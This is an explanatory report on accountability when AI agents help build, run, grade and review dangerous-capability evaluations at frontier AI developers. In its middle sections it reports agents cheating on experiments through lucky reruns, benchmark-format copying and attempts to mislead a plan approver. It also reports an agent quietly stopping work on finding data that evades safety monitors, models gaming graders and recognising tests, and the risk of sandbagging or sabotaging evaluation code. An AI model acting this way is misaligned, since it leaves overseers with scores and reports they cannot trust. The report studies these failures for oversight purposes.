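# Who answers for a dangerous-capability evaluation run mostly by AI agents

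## What a dangerous-capability evaluation decides, and what answering for it means

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable grave harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack. The company that trains and releases the model (its developer) runs these tests during training and before release, and uses the results to decide which safeguards the model needs or whether to hold it back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first company policy for making these decisions in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's policy analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

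AI agents now do much of the testing. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. An evaluator agent designs, builds, runs, grades or analyses an evaluation, and the tested model is the one whose capabilities the evaluation measures. The two are easy to confuse because both may be copies of the same model, but a tested model that misbehaves is a separate problem from an evaluator agent that writes a faulty test. If one agent wrote the test and another read the results, it is no longer obvious who has to answer for a wrong result.

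### From a score to a decision

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a believable path to harm. A high score on a hard task is not enough to show this, so an evaluation has to specify the harm, the person attempting it and the constraint the model might weaken. Two biology studies that CSIS cites illustrate the difference between helping with a task and enabling harm. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, and help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed the steps.

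Developers connect scores to decisions through thresholds, the levels of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new type of weapon with that potential.

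Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, fell between the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company counts anything above 0.80 as notable. On a virology quiz with images it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. It also outperformed at least three quarters of 57 human specialists at designing RNA sequences, a test meant as an early indicator for CB-2. Anthropic nonetheless placed it below CB-2, largely because of the judgment of experts who had worked with it. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak questions without challenging them and presented guesses as firm figures. The company released it with the CB-1 safeguards, which include classifiers that screen conversations in real time and protections against theft of the model. It also added some wider restrictions on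 research biology as a precaution.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at Critical needs safeguards while it is still in development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal.

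On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. A firmer finding came in September. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

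Neither decision followed automatically from a number. OpenAI acted in August because it could not rule something out. Anthropic let expert opinion outweigh high automated scores, which was defensible given what the experts saw but leaves outsiders unable to predict the next decision. Anthropic concedes in its scaling policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the successor model, Mythos 5.2, was below CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered that threshold.

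A developer can also change the wording of a threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" the people who might build them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give such people significant help, so the same test results might have supported the opposite decision under the old wording.

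### The stages of an evaluation

The work begins with choosing a threat, which means specifying the harm, who would attempt it, and what resources they would have. A threat that nobody thinks of at this stage goes untested. Anthropic's biology team looks at whether a model can help someone through a long process with many points of failure, and gives less weight to single dangerous answers.

Next, specialists write tasks, which are nearly always stand-ins because nobody will build a weapon to test whether the model helps. Anthropic developed its long virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. It developed its RNA test with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, which kept the sequences unpublished so that no model could have been trained on them.

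Engineers then build the harness, the software that gives the tested model its tasks and tools and records what it does. The harness settings affect the score. In the RNA test, each model had two hours of tool use, one graphics processor and a million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The human participants had two to three hours. Different limits could have changed the result. Anthropic ran a second version with 24 hours and twice the tokens, but it also gave the models earlier attempts to learn from.

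The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's full ability. A model that refuses a dangerous request scores zero on it, however capable it is, so Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version from which it has removed the training to refuse, though even that version occasionally refused. Tools can matter as much as whether the model refuses. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of one class of software flaws on a published benchmark. With better tools, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

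Evaluators run the test for the record only at this stage. A single run can mislead, so they repeat it; Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at the RNA task. They also test several snapshots, copies of the model saved at different points in training. Anthropic counted every snapshot's scores towards its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, because some snapshots were better at biology and others at hacking (*System Card*, 2026). Each run produces a transcript, the full record of what the tested model did.

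A person, a program or another model scores the transcripts or the finished work. These graders sometimes reject good work and accept bad work. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, models design DNA and the designs are scored automatically. Anthropic warns that the scoring may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not, and it plans to drop the test.

The analyst turns the scores into a finding by comparing them with human results and with earlier models. Two of the chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, but a third expert gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. The analyst has to decide what to make of this disagreement, because no formula reconciles the ratings.

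The developer then reports, which Anthropic does in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies each new model and gives its evaluation results, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. A periodic risk report assesses the danger from all the company's models together, including how well the safeguards work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, has sections on threat models, monitoring and changes to the thresholds themselves, though the public version omits some sensitive material. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists most evaluations under the threshold they inform and puts purely informational tests under separate headings.

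Review comes last, although reviewers may also see earlier drafts. At Anthropic, an internal team critiques the capability findings before the company's leaders decide. An outside evaluator (an organisation, other than the developer, that builds, runs or reviews evaluations) may add its own view. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that examined Mythos 5.2, worked under an unpaid agreement. It drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. This arrangement is more independent than an internal review, but less so than a reader might assume from the word "independent".

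Evaluator agents can do some of the work in almost all of these stages, from writing the harness to reading transcripts. They can even help with review. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, contains a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment.

Regulators and the public also depend on the evaluation, though neither takes part in it. Regulators in California and the European Union set rules for how developers assess and report severe risks, and Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for them. The public reads what the developer publishes and is exposed to the consequences if the finding is wrong.

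### Three ways to answer for a result

To "answer for" a result can mean giving the reasons for it. This is part of sign-off, in which a named person or body formally accepts the result as a basis for a decision. It can also mean being the source of a mistake. Attribution identifies who or what introduced the mistake, and at which stage. A third meaning is bearing the penalty or the cost, which is liability.

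In the following invented case, one party makes the error, another approves the release, and a third pays for the damage. A developer called Northgate hires an outside evaluator called Tern to test a new model's hacking skills. At Tern, an evaluator agent writes the grading program. The program recognises answers in only one format, so it marks most of the model's successful attacks as failures, and nobody checks its marks against the transcripts. Northgate's head of safety receives a score of 12 percent when the true figure is 70, accepts it as proof that the model is below the threshold, and signs off on the release. Five months later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues both companies, loses, and pays for the recovery itself.

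Northgate has to explain why it relied on the score. The error was Tern's, because its agent wrote the faulty program and its staff let it through. The hospital, which had never heard of the evaluation, bears the cost. If the hospital had won its case against Northgate, the company that signed would also have paid, but the error would still have been Tern's.

Investigators can trace the fault to a line of code the agent wrote, and that may be what they need to fix the program. But the agent has no money to pay damages and no job to lose, and naming it as the source doesn't help the hospital work out whom to sue.

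### Missed dangers and false alarms

Tern's error was a missed danger, which means wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The opposite error, wrongly concluding that a model has one, is a false alarm.

An alarm, whether true or false, can quickly delay training and use up computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first Astra announcement, describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training, a large training run on hold and many other jobs still waiting for more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. An evaluation incident in July had prompted some of these measures, and the concern about Astra proved well founded. If it had been groundless, OpenAI's own researchers would have had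 good reason to recheck the test.

Customers notice caution as well. When a filter keeps blocking their legitimate work, they complain, and the developer loses business until it responds. Anthropic warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Three months later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it described a temporarily wider safety margin in cybersecurity while it worked to reduce false positives.

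A missed danger produces no such complaint, because a low score from a weak model looks the same as a low score from a strong model in a broken test. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this ambiguity is built into the method. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator gave it poor tools or that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The model may also have a dangerous skill that nobody thought to test.

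Barnett and Thiergart accept a limit to their argument. In principle, evaluators judging the risk of misuse need to find only what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. They also have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safeguards. But Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would overlook important threats or fail to bring out what models could do. The evaluators' advantage also disappears if someone steals the model.

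The evidence since then mostly supports their worry. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not find one. It still judged the model unlikely to be able to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgement relied on earlier trends and a little information from Anthropic. In February, Anthropic had already written that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached its capability thresholds, partly because they were nearing the top scores on the tests designed to rule this out.

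Developers can respond by treating doubt as a positive result. Anthropic did this when it applied the CB-1 safeguards to models it could not confidently place above or below the threshold, and OpenAI did the same with Astra in August. This leads to more false alarms but fewer missed dangers. It helps only when someone has doubts, and gradual progress gives people little reason to doubt. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around these models' remaining weaknesses, and is not convinced that Anthropic's biology tests would show beforehand that this had become possible.

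Releasing the model may not expose the error either. Months may pass before anyone misuses the capability, and an investigator who finds the damage may not connect it to a particular model, let alone to a grading program that an agent wrote. A developer orders a rerun, a repeat of all or part of an evaluation, when someone finds or suspects a fault, but a reassuring score that lets a product ship on time gives people at the company little reason to suspect one.

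## What AI agents do in an evaluation, and how reliably

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to help evaluate itself. Staff ran the model through Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to debug the evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) could use this role to influence the tests that measure it. The company expected the problem to grow, because teams on short schedules may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

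Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case because it considered models trained with its current methods unlikely to have coherent dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. Critics called this reasoning circular because Anthropic had looked for those goals partly with tools that the model had helped to fix.

The criticism weakens the evidence from Anthropic's own tests, but Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, collected reports from pilot users, and gave the model to three outside testers: the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. An agent that changed Anthropic's test code would not have changed the outside testers' code. However, Apollo Research could not draw a firm conclusion about the model's alignment because the model recognised too often that it was in a test. Anthropic therefore relied rather heavily on a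 general belief about its training methods, which may well be right but which outsiders can do little to check.

Both of Anthropic's reasons also concern sabotage. But an agent can make a faulty fix by accident, and a hurried engineer may not notice. Such mistakes are probably much more common than sabotage, and they can change a score substantially. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on a public benchmark of command-line tasks, the model scored 57.5 percent in one harness and 64.7 percent in another. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an experimental scaffold (the software that organises a model's work) more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance. If an agent's repair broke this kind of software and nobody noticed, the tested model would look weaker than it is.

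In its statement, Anthropic did not say which evaluations the agents had worked on, how many changes they had made or how many of those changes were wrong. But agents did not run the whole evaluation. People ran trials with human participants, 16 employees answered a survey about what the model could do, specialist teams summarised the findings, and two senior officers made the decision.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published two months later, has no separate section on the practice. The later card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes models working throughout the alignment assessment, which examines how a model behaves. Other developers may divide the work differently.

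### Choosing the danger and designing the test

People choose which dangers to test for, using limited information. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of who might build biological weapons, which capabilities they would need and how a model's abilities would translate into real risk, partly because access to information is restricted. An agent working for Anthropic would presumably face the same restrictions.

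frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, offers a rule of thumb for what people can delegate. Agents suit tasks with a numerical result that anyone can easily check, even when nobody fully trusts the agent. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, work out the threats and interpret surprising results.

The closest measurement of whether agents could take over those decisions as well comes from safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human experts.

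To build the test, Baig and colleagues had Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer. The 77 percent is an estimate of how often other researchers who weren't part of the discussion agreed with it.

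Guessing on 92 pairs gives a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models and not others. Models that saw examples often used crude shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a given researcher liked.

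The models made systematic errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

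There is reason for caution about the human figure too. Researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before discussion and without any filtering for confidence, which is hardly better than guessing. They had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. TASTE therefore measures agreement with quick expert preferences, and nobody has checked whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

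Models do much better once someone has given them the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) set models eight open-ended problems from AI research and measured how efficiently they designed experiments and drew conclusions. The same coding agent ran every model's experiments, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the baseline. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, meaning it could reach the same score with less than half the computing. It did so at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The efficiency estimate is imprecise, but its whole 95 percent confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37, is above 1, the level at which the model would only match the baseline.

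These results are compatible because the model in TasteVal sees how each experiment turned out and can correct itself, whereas a model comparing two proposals in TASTE gets no feedback. Choosing a threat is more like TASTE, since the developer may not learn for months or years whether it overlooked something. An agent's skill at designing experiments therefore doesn't show that it can also choose which danger to investigate.

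### Running experiments against a score

Once a test produces a score, agents can make hundreds of attempts to change it. Elicitation involves this kind of work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) measured how well agents handle a similar task, training small models out of bad behaviour.

They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write the code and train the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator then scored the result. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

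closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed half of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean multiplies its terms, so a method that failed to improve on even one benchmark scored zero overall.

The agents succeeded on all ten failures. In each case, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers on a single open problem, which was how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

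Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience of seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. But the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and they later narrowed the study's title, limiting the claim to "well-characterized" failures and dropping the word "reliably".

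Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers manually inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses, so the agents never had to decide whether it measured deception or something else. That decision is often the hardest part of a dangerous-capability evaluation.

Each method in the study had to pass a check that it had not damaged the target model's general abilities, and all ten winning methods passed. Yet the models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Because the samples were small, the check could catch only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues explain that passing rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged. An agent that summarised the check as "passed" would be accurate, but a manager could easily take that to mean the model had lost nothing.

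The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor read the full record of every run, including the agent's reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed each run that the monitor flagged. These checks confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same method to get a better score by chance. In ten, it created training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. Some agents did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues did not select any of them as a final result.

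This is the closest thing to an error rate for agents doing such work, but it includes only the cheating that the monitor caught and leaves out honest mistakes. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent more intent on reward could tamper with scoring or report only its favourable runs.

In this study a high score indicated a safer model, so a lucky rerun exaggerated safety. In a dangerous-capability evaluation a high score indicates danger, so the same trick would cause a false alarm, which someone would probably investigate. It would be more worrying if an agent had a reason to keep the score low or stop early, and an instruction to finish before a release date might give it one.

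### When agents share their notes

Several agents working on the same problem can save time by reading one another's results. The five agents in Chen and colleagues' study posted theirs to a shared forum. On sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap with the forum and 17.1 percent without it, but the researchers ran each version only once.

Agents that share information could also give each other a reason to stop. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's August risk report in which several Claude agents were searching for training data that looks harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scoring system. The researchers rarely interacted with the agents and followed the work mainly through scores, datasets and summaries.

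One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task effectively meant optimising data to get past safety monitoring. Although it acknowledged that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, it stopped looking for new techniques and only polished existing ones. It recorded the decision in the notebook, where any of the other agents could read it and do the same.

Nobody had tampered with anything, and the agent had recorded its actions in the notebook. But in a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same behaviour could lead evaluators to miss a danger. When agents stop looking for better ways to draw out a model's ability, the score levels off, just as it would if the model had reached its limit. A person could tell the difference by reading the notebook.

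Outsiders know about this case because Anthropic wrote about it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report contains a lot of information the company did not have to disclose, some of it rather alarming. Similar cases may have occurred at companies that publish less.

### Trials that need people

Agents cannot replace the participants in a test of what a model enables people to do. In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with the model's help, and researchers compare their work with that of people who had less help or a different model. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model themselves and judge how useful its answers would be to an attacker. Anthropic used both in its biology assessments of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, alongside automated tests. Doubts raised by such experts also kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher biological threshold.

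Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on automated biology tasks. In the expert uplift trial, however, it was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and participants made slightly more critical errors with it. Some of the model's own errors led to protocols that would not have worked, and Anthropic cited those errors when it concluded that the model had not crossed the next threshold. If agents had run the automated tasks and nobody had run the trial, Anthropic would have seen only the improvement.

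A trial with people can mislead too, because participants vary in skill and a small difference between two models may be due to chance. It is also slow and expensive. Anthropic described its conclusion on biology as less clear than it would like. But the trial tested how useful the model was to a person, which the automated tasks could only approximate.

Developers also depend more on human judgement as automated tests become less informative. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of one set of hacking challenges when it had 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress. On research ability, the model had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out the next threshold. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and on its survey, in which none of the 16 respondents thought the model could fully replace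 an entry-level remote researcher. By August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had also reached their ceiling, and it rated the risk as low with noticeably less conviction. The automated tests, where agents can save the most work, are therefore becoming less useful for deciding whether to release a model.

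Outside evaluators also work to tight schedules, which makes it tempting to delegate work to AI agents. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, received access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and submitted its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

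During those weeks, SecureBio noticed that an early version of the model rarely refused requests in one of its tests when the external filters were off. Earlier OpenAI models had behaved differently at the same stage, and the versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. A program could have counted the refusals, but someone had to decide that the low number was worth reporting while the model was still changing.

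### Automated behavioural audits

AI models carry out most of an automated behavioural audit, which tests how a model behaves across many simulated situations. A person writes an instruction naming the behaviour to look for. An investigator agent invents a scenario and talks with the tested model, often over several turns. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it.

Chen and colleagues used Petri, an open-source auditing tool, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both investigator and judge. The judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 according to the worst behaviour in it. In the audit on disguised harmful requests, a clear refusal scored 1, and concrete help that someone could act on scored at least 8.

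For its automated audit of Opus 4.8, Anthropic conducted about 2,600 investigation sessions, using models that included Mythos Preview and a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. Few teams could read that many conversations before a release, so the choice is often between an automated audit and a much smaller manual one.

An audit of this kind can find misconduct that nobody had thought to test for. However, it measures how a model tends to behave, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures its abilities. A model may behave well in 2,600 conversations and still be able to design a weapon.

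The tested model can also recognise that the scenarios are invented. Opus 4.8 rated fully simulated sessions as less realistic than real ones. When the UK AI Security Institute asked it to distinguish evaluations from real use, the model was right 79 percent of the time. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, reassuring audit results may be partly due to the investigator's unconvincing scenarios.

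The investigator may also be less capable than the model it investigates, since developers usually have to evaluate a new model with older ones. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8 to behave better. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. This suggests that a somewhat weaker agent can do useful work on a stronger model. But the score also came from Petri, so both the training and the measurement would have missed any misconduct that the audit could not detect.

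### Grading and reading transcripts

A grader needs little judgement when an answer is a number or a program that either runs or fails. Grading errors are harder to find when a model grades the quality of a long answer. The model can apply the same standard to thousands of transcripts, but it can also repeat the same mistake across them.

The order effect in TASTE is a mistake of this kind. Baig and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging removed the bias from the score but did not improve the models' judgement, and models that were more sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate. When Fable 5 rated one proposal at a time, which is closer to how a grader scores a single transcript, its ratings implied the right preference in 58 percent of cases.

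Developers also worry that models favour work from their own family. Anthropic includes a self-preference test in its system cards, and for Opus 4.8 it checked whether a Claude judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's. It took the result as evidence that favouritism had little effect on its scores, but acknowledged that scores from Opus 4.7 on a related test might carry over that model's biases.

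The label test addresses only part of the problem, because even an unbiased judge can share factual errors with the model it grades. If both models wrongly treat a laboratory step as essential, the judge will fail an answer that omits it, even if the shorter procedure works, and the evaluation will understate the tested model's capability. If both wrongly treat a useless step as effective, the evaluation will overstate that capability. Removing the label would not change either result. Using a judge from a different developer might, although models trained on much the same public text could share the error too.

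Reading transcripts for signs of misconduct is harder still, because the reader does not know in advance what to look for. Anthropic had Opus 4.7 summarise transcripts from the training of Opus 4.8. In about 0.1 percent of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had written about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity in a sample of episodes and found signs of the model adapting its behaviour to exploit a grader in about 0.5 percent of them.

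The two figures are not directly comparable. The larger one includes behaviour that Anthropic considers benign, and it depends on how the researchers phrased their questions about the internal activity. Still, the comparison suggests that some relevant reasoning never appears in the text, so even a careful agent reading transcripts cannot find it. Anthropic conceded that reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to monitor this behaviour reliably.

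### Reporting and review

Agents have also begun to review the reports. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to internal discussions about the Opus 4.8 system card and to a nearly final draft. The model judged the assessment mostly accurate and suggested three improvements. It recommended acknowledging that no evaluation tested for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well during training to avoid being changed; linking a pattern in user feedback more clearly to the findings about Opus 4.8's internals; and confirming that a claim about late training applied to the version Anthropic was releasing.

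These suggestions were useful, and the last concerned a detail that a reader outside the company could not have checked and a busy colleague might have overlooked. But Mythos Preview was also one of the models that had conducted the behavioural audits, and it came from the same family as the model under review. An additional reviewer provides less assurance if it has the same blind spots as the others.

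## Who signs off on the results

Agents can draft an evaluation's findings and comment on the report, but people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still decide whether to accept the findings. All three companies have published how they go from a test result to a release decision. An outsider can sometimes trace that decision to a particular officer, but sometimes only to a committee.

### Anthropic

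Anthropic's biology team, its cybersecurity team and a new team called Takeoff Intel tested Claude Opus 4.6 and summarised their findings in a Capabilities Report. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report. Both the report and the criticism went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's scaling policy. According to Anthropic, those two decided which safeguards the model needed. The company also consulted outside experts on the final results, and the stress testers commented on the last version of the report.

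The decision-makers receive the criticism along with the report, so the people who wrote the report can't hide an objection from them. But the critics work for a company that the chief executive runs, and Anthropic's account of the process mentions nobody who can overrule the two officers. The board could presumably replace a chief executive whose judgement it distrusted, but that would be a drastic way to correct a test result.

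Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 under an older version of its policy, when the main question was whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the policy in force since February 2026. *Section 2*, a summary of part of that model's system card, lists the main changes, none of which concerns who decides. Anthropic now gives less weight to yes-or-no thresholds and more to an overall judgement of risk, and it publishes regular risk reports. If a new model is "significantly more capable", the company must discuss how that model affects the previous risk report.

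A wrong answer to the new question is harder to detect. If Anthropic finds that a model can't do a certain job and the model then does it, everyone can see the mistake. But almost nothing short of a catastrophe would show that a finding of "very low" risk was wrong.

Conclusions also rely on earlier conclusions more than they used to. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it noted that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already assessed as very low. It also noted that it had found no new concerning alignment properties. This avoids much repeated work, but if the Fable 5 assessment contained an error, the people who accepted the Opus 5 assessment would have accepted that error too.

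### OpenAI

OpenAI still works from its Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws, calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go into a Capabilities Report, but the framework's description of this step does not specify which team compiles it. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study.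 If the model needs safeguards, the group also uses a second report to judge whether they are good enough.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. On paper, OpenAI specifies more clearly than Anthropic who can overrule whom. OpenAI also lets any employee request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material, so employees outside the official review may also challenge a doubtful finding.

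The arrangement is weakest when a model scores low. If the automated results stay below the warning levels, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. A broken grading program like the one in the Northgate example would produce low scores, so a missed danger could get less scrutiny than a false alarm. The group can consider how sound the methods were, and OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. But the group may not know that an agent wrote the grading program. The Capabilities Report has to include "noteworthy observations" that affect how to read the results, and the people compiling it decide whether an agent's authorship is noteworthy.

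The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If OpenAI did move the team's members to other groups, it might still run the same tests, but outsiders would find it harder to tell who had prepared the findings.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Internal deployment is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, staff messages and OpenAI's source code. A mistaken capability finding could therefore cause harm before anyone considers a public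 release.

日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves it unclear who accepts the result when the group does not examine it. The group also decides whether to publish an incident when staff disagree. The people who accepted a test result could therefore decide whether the public learns that something went wrong with it. They might well choose to publish, but they would have a conflict of interest.

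### Google DeepMind

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". The company tests its models regularly and sets alert thresholds that should give it time to react before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release. The 2025 update extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

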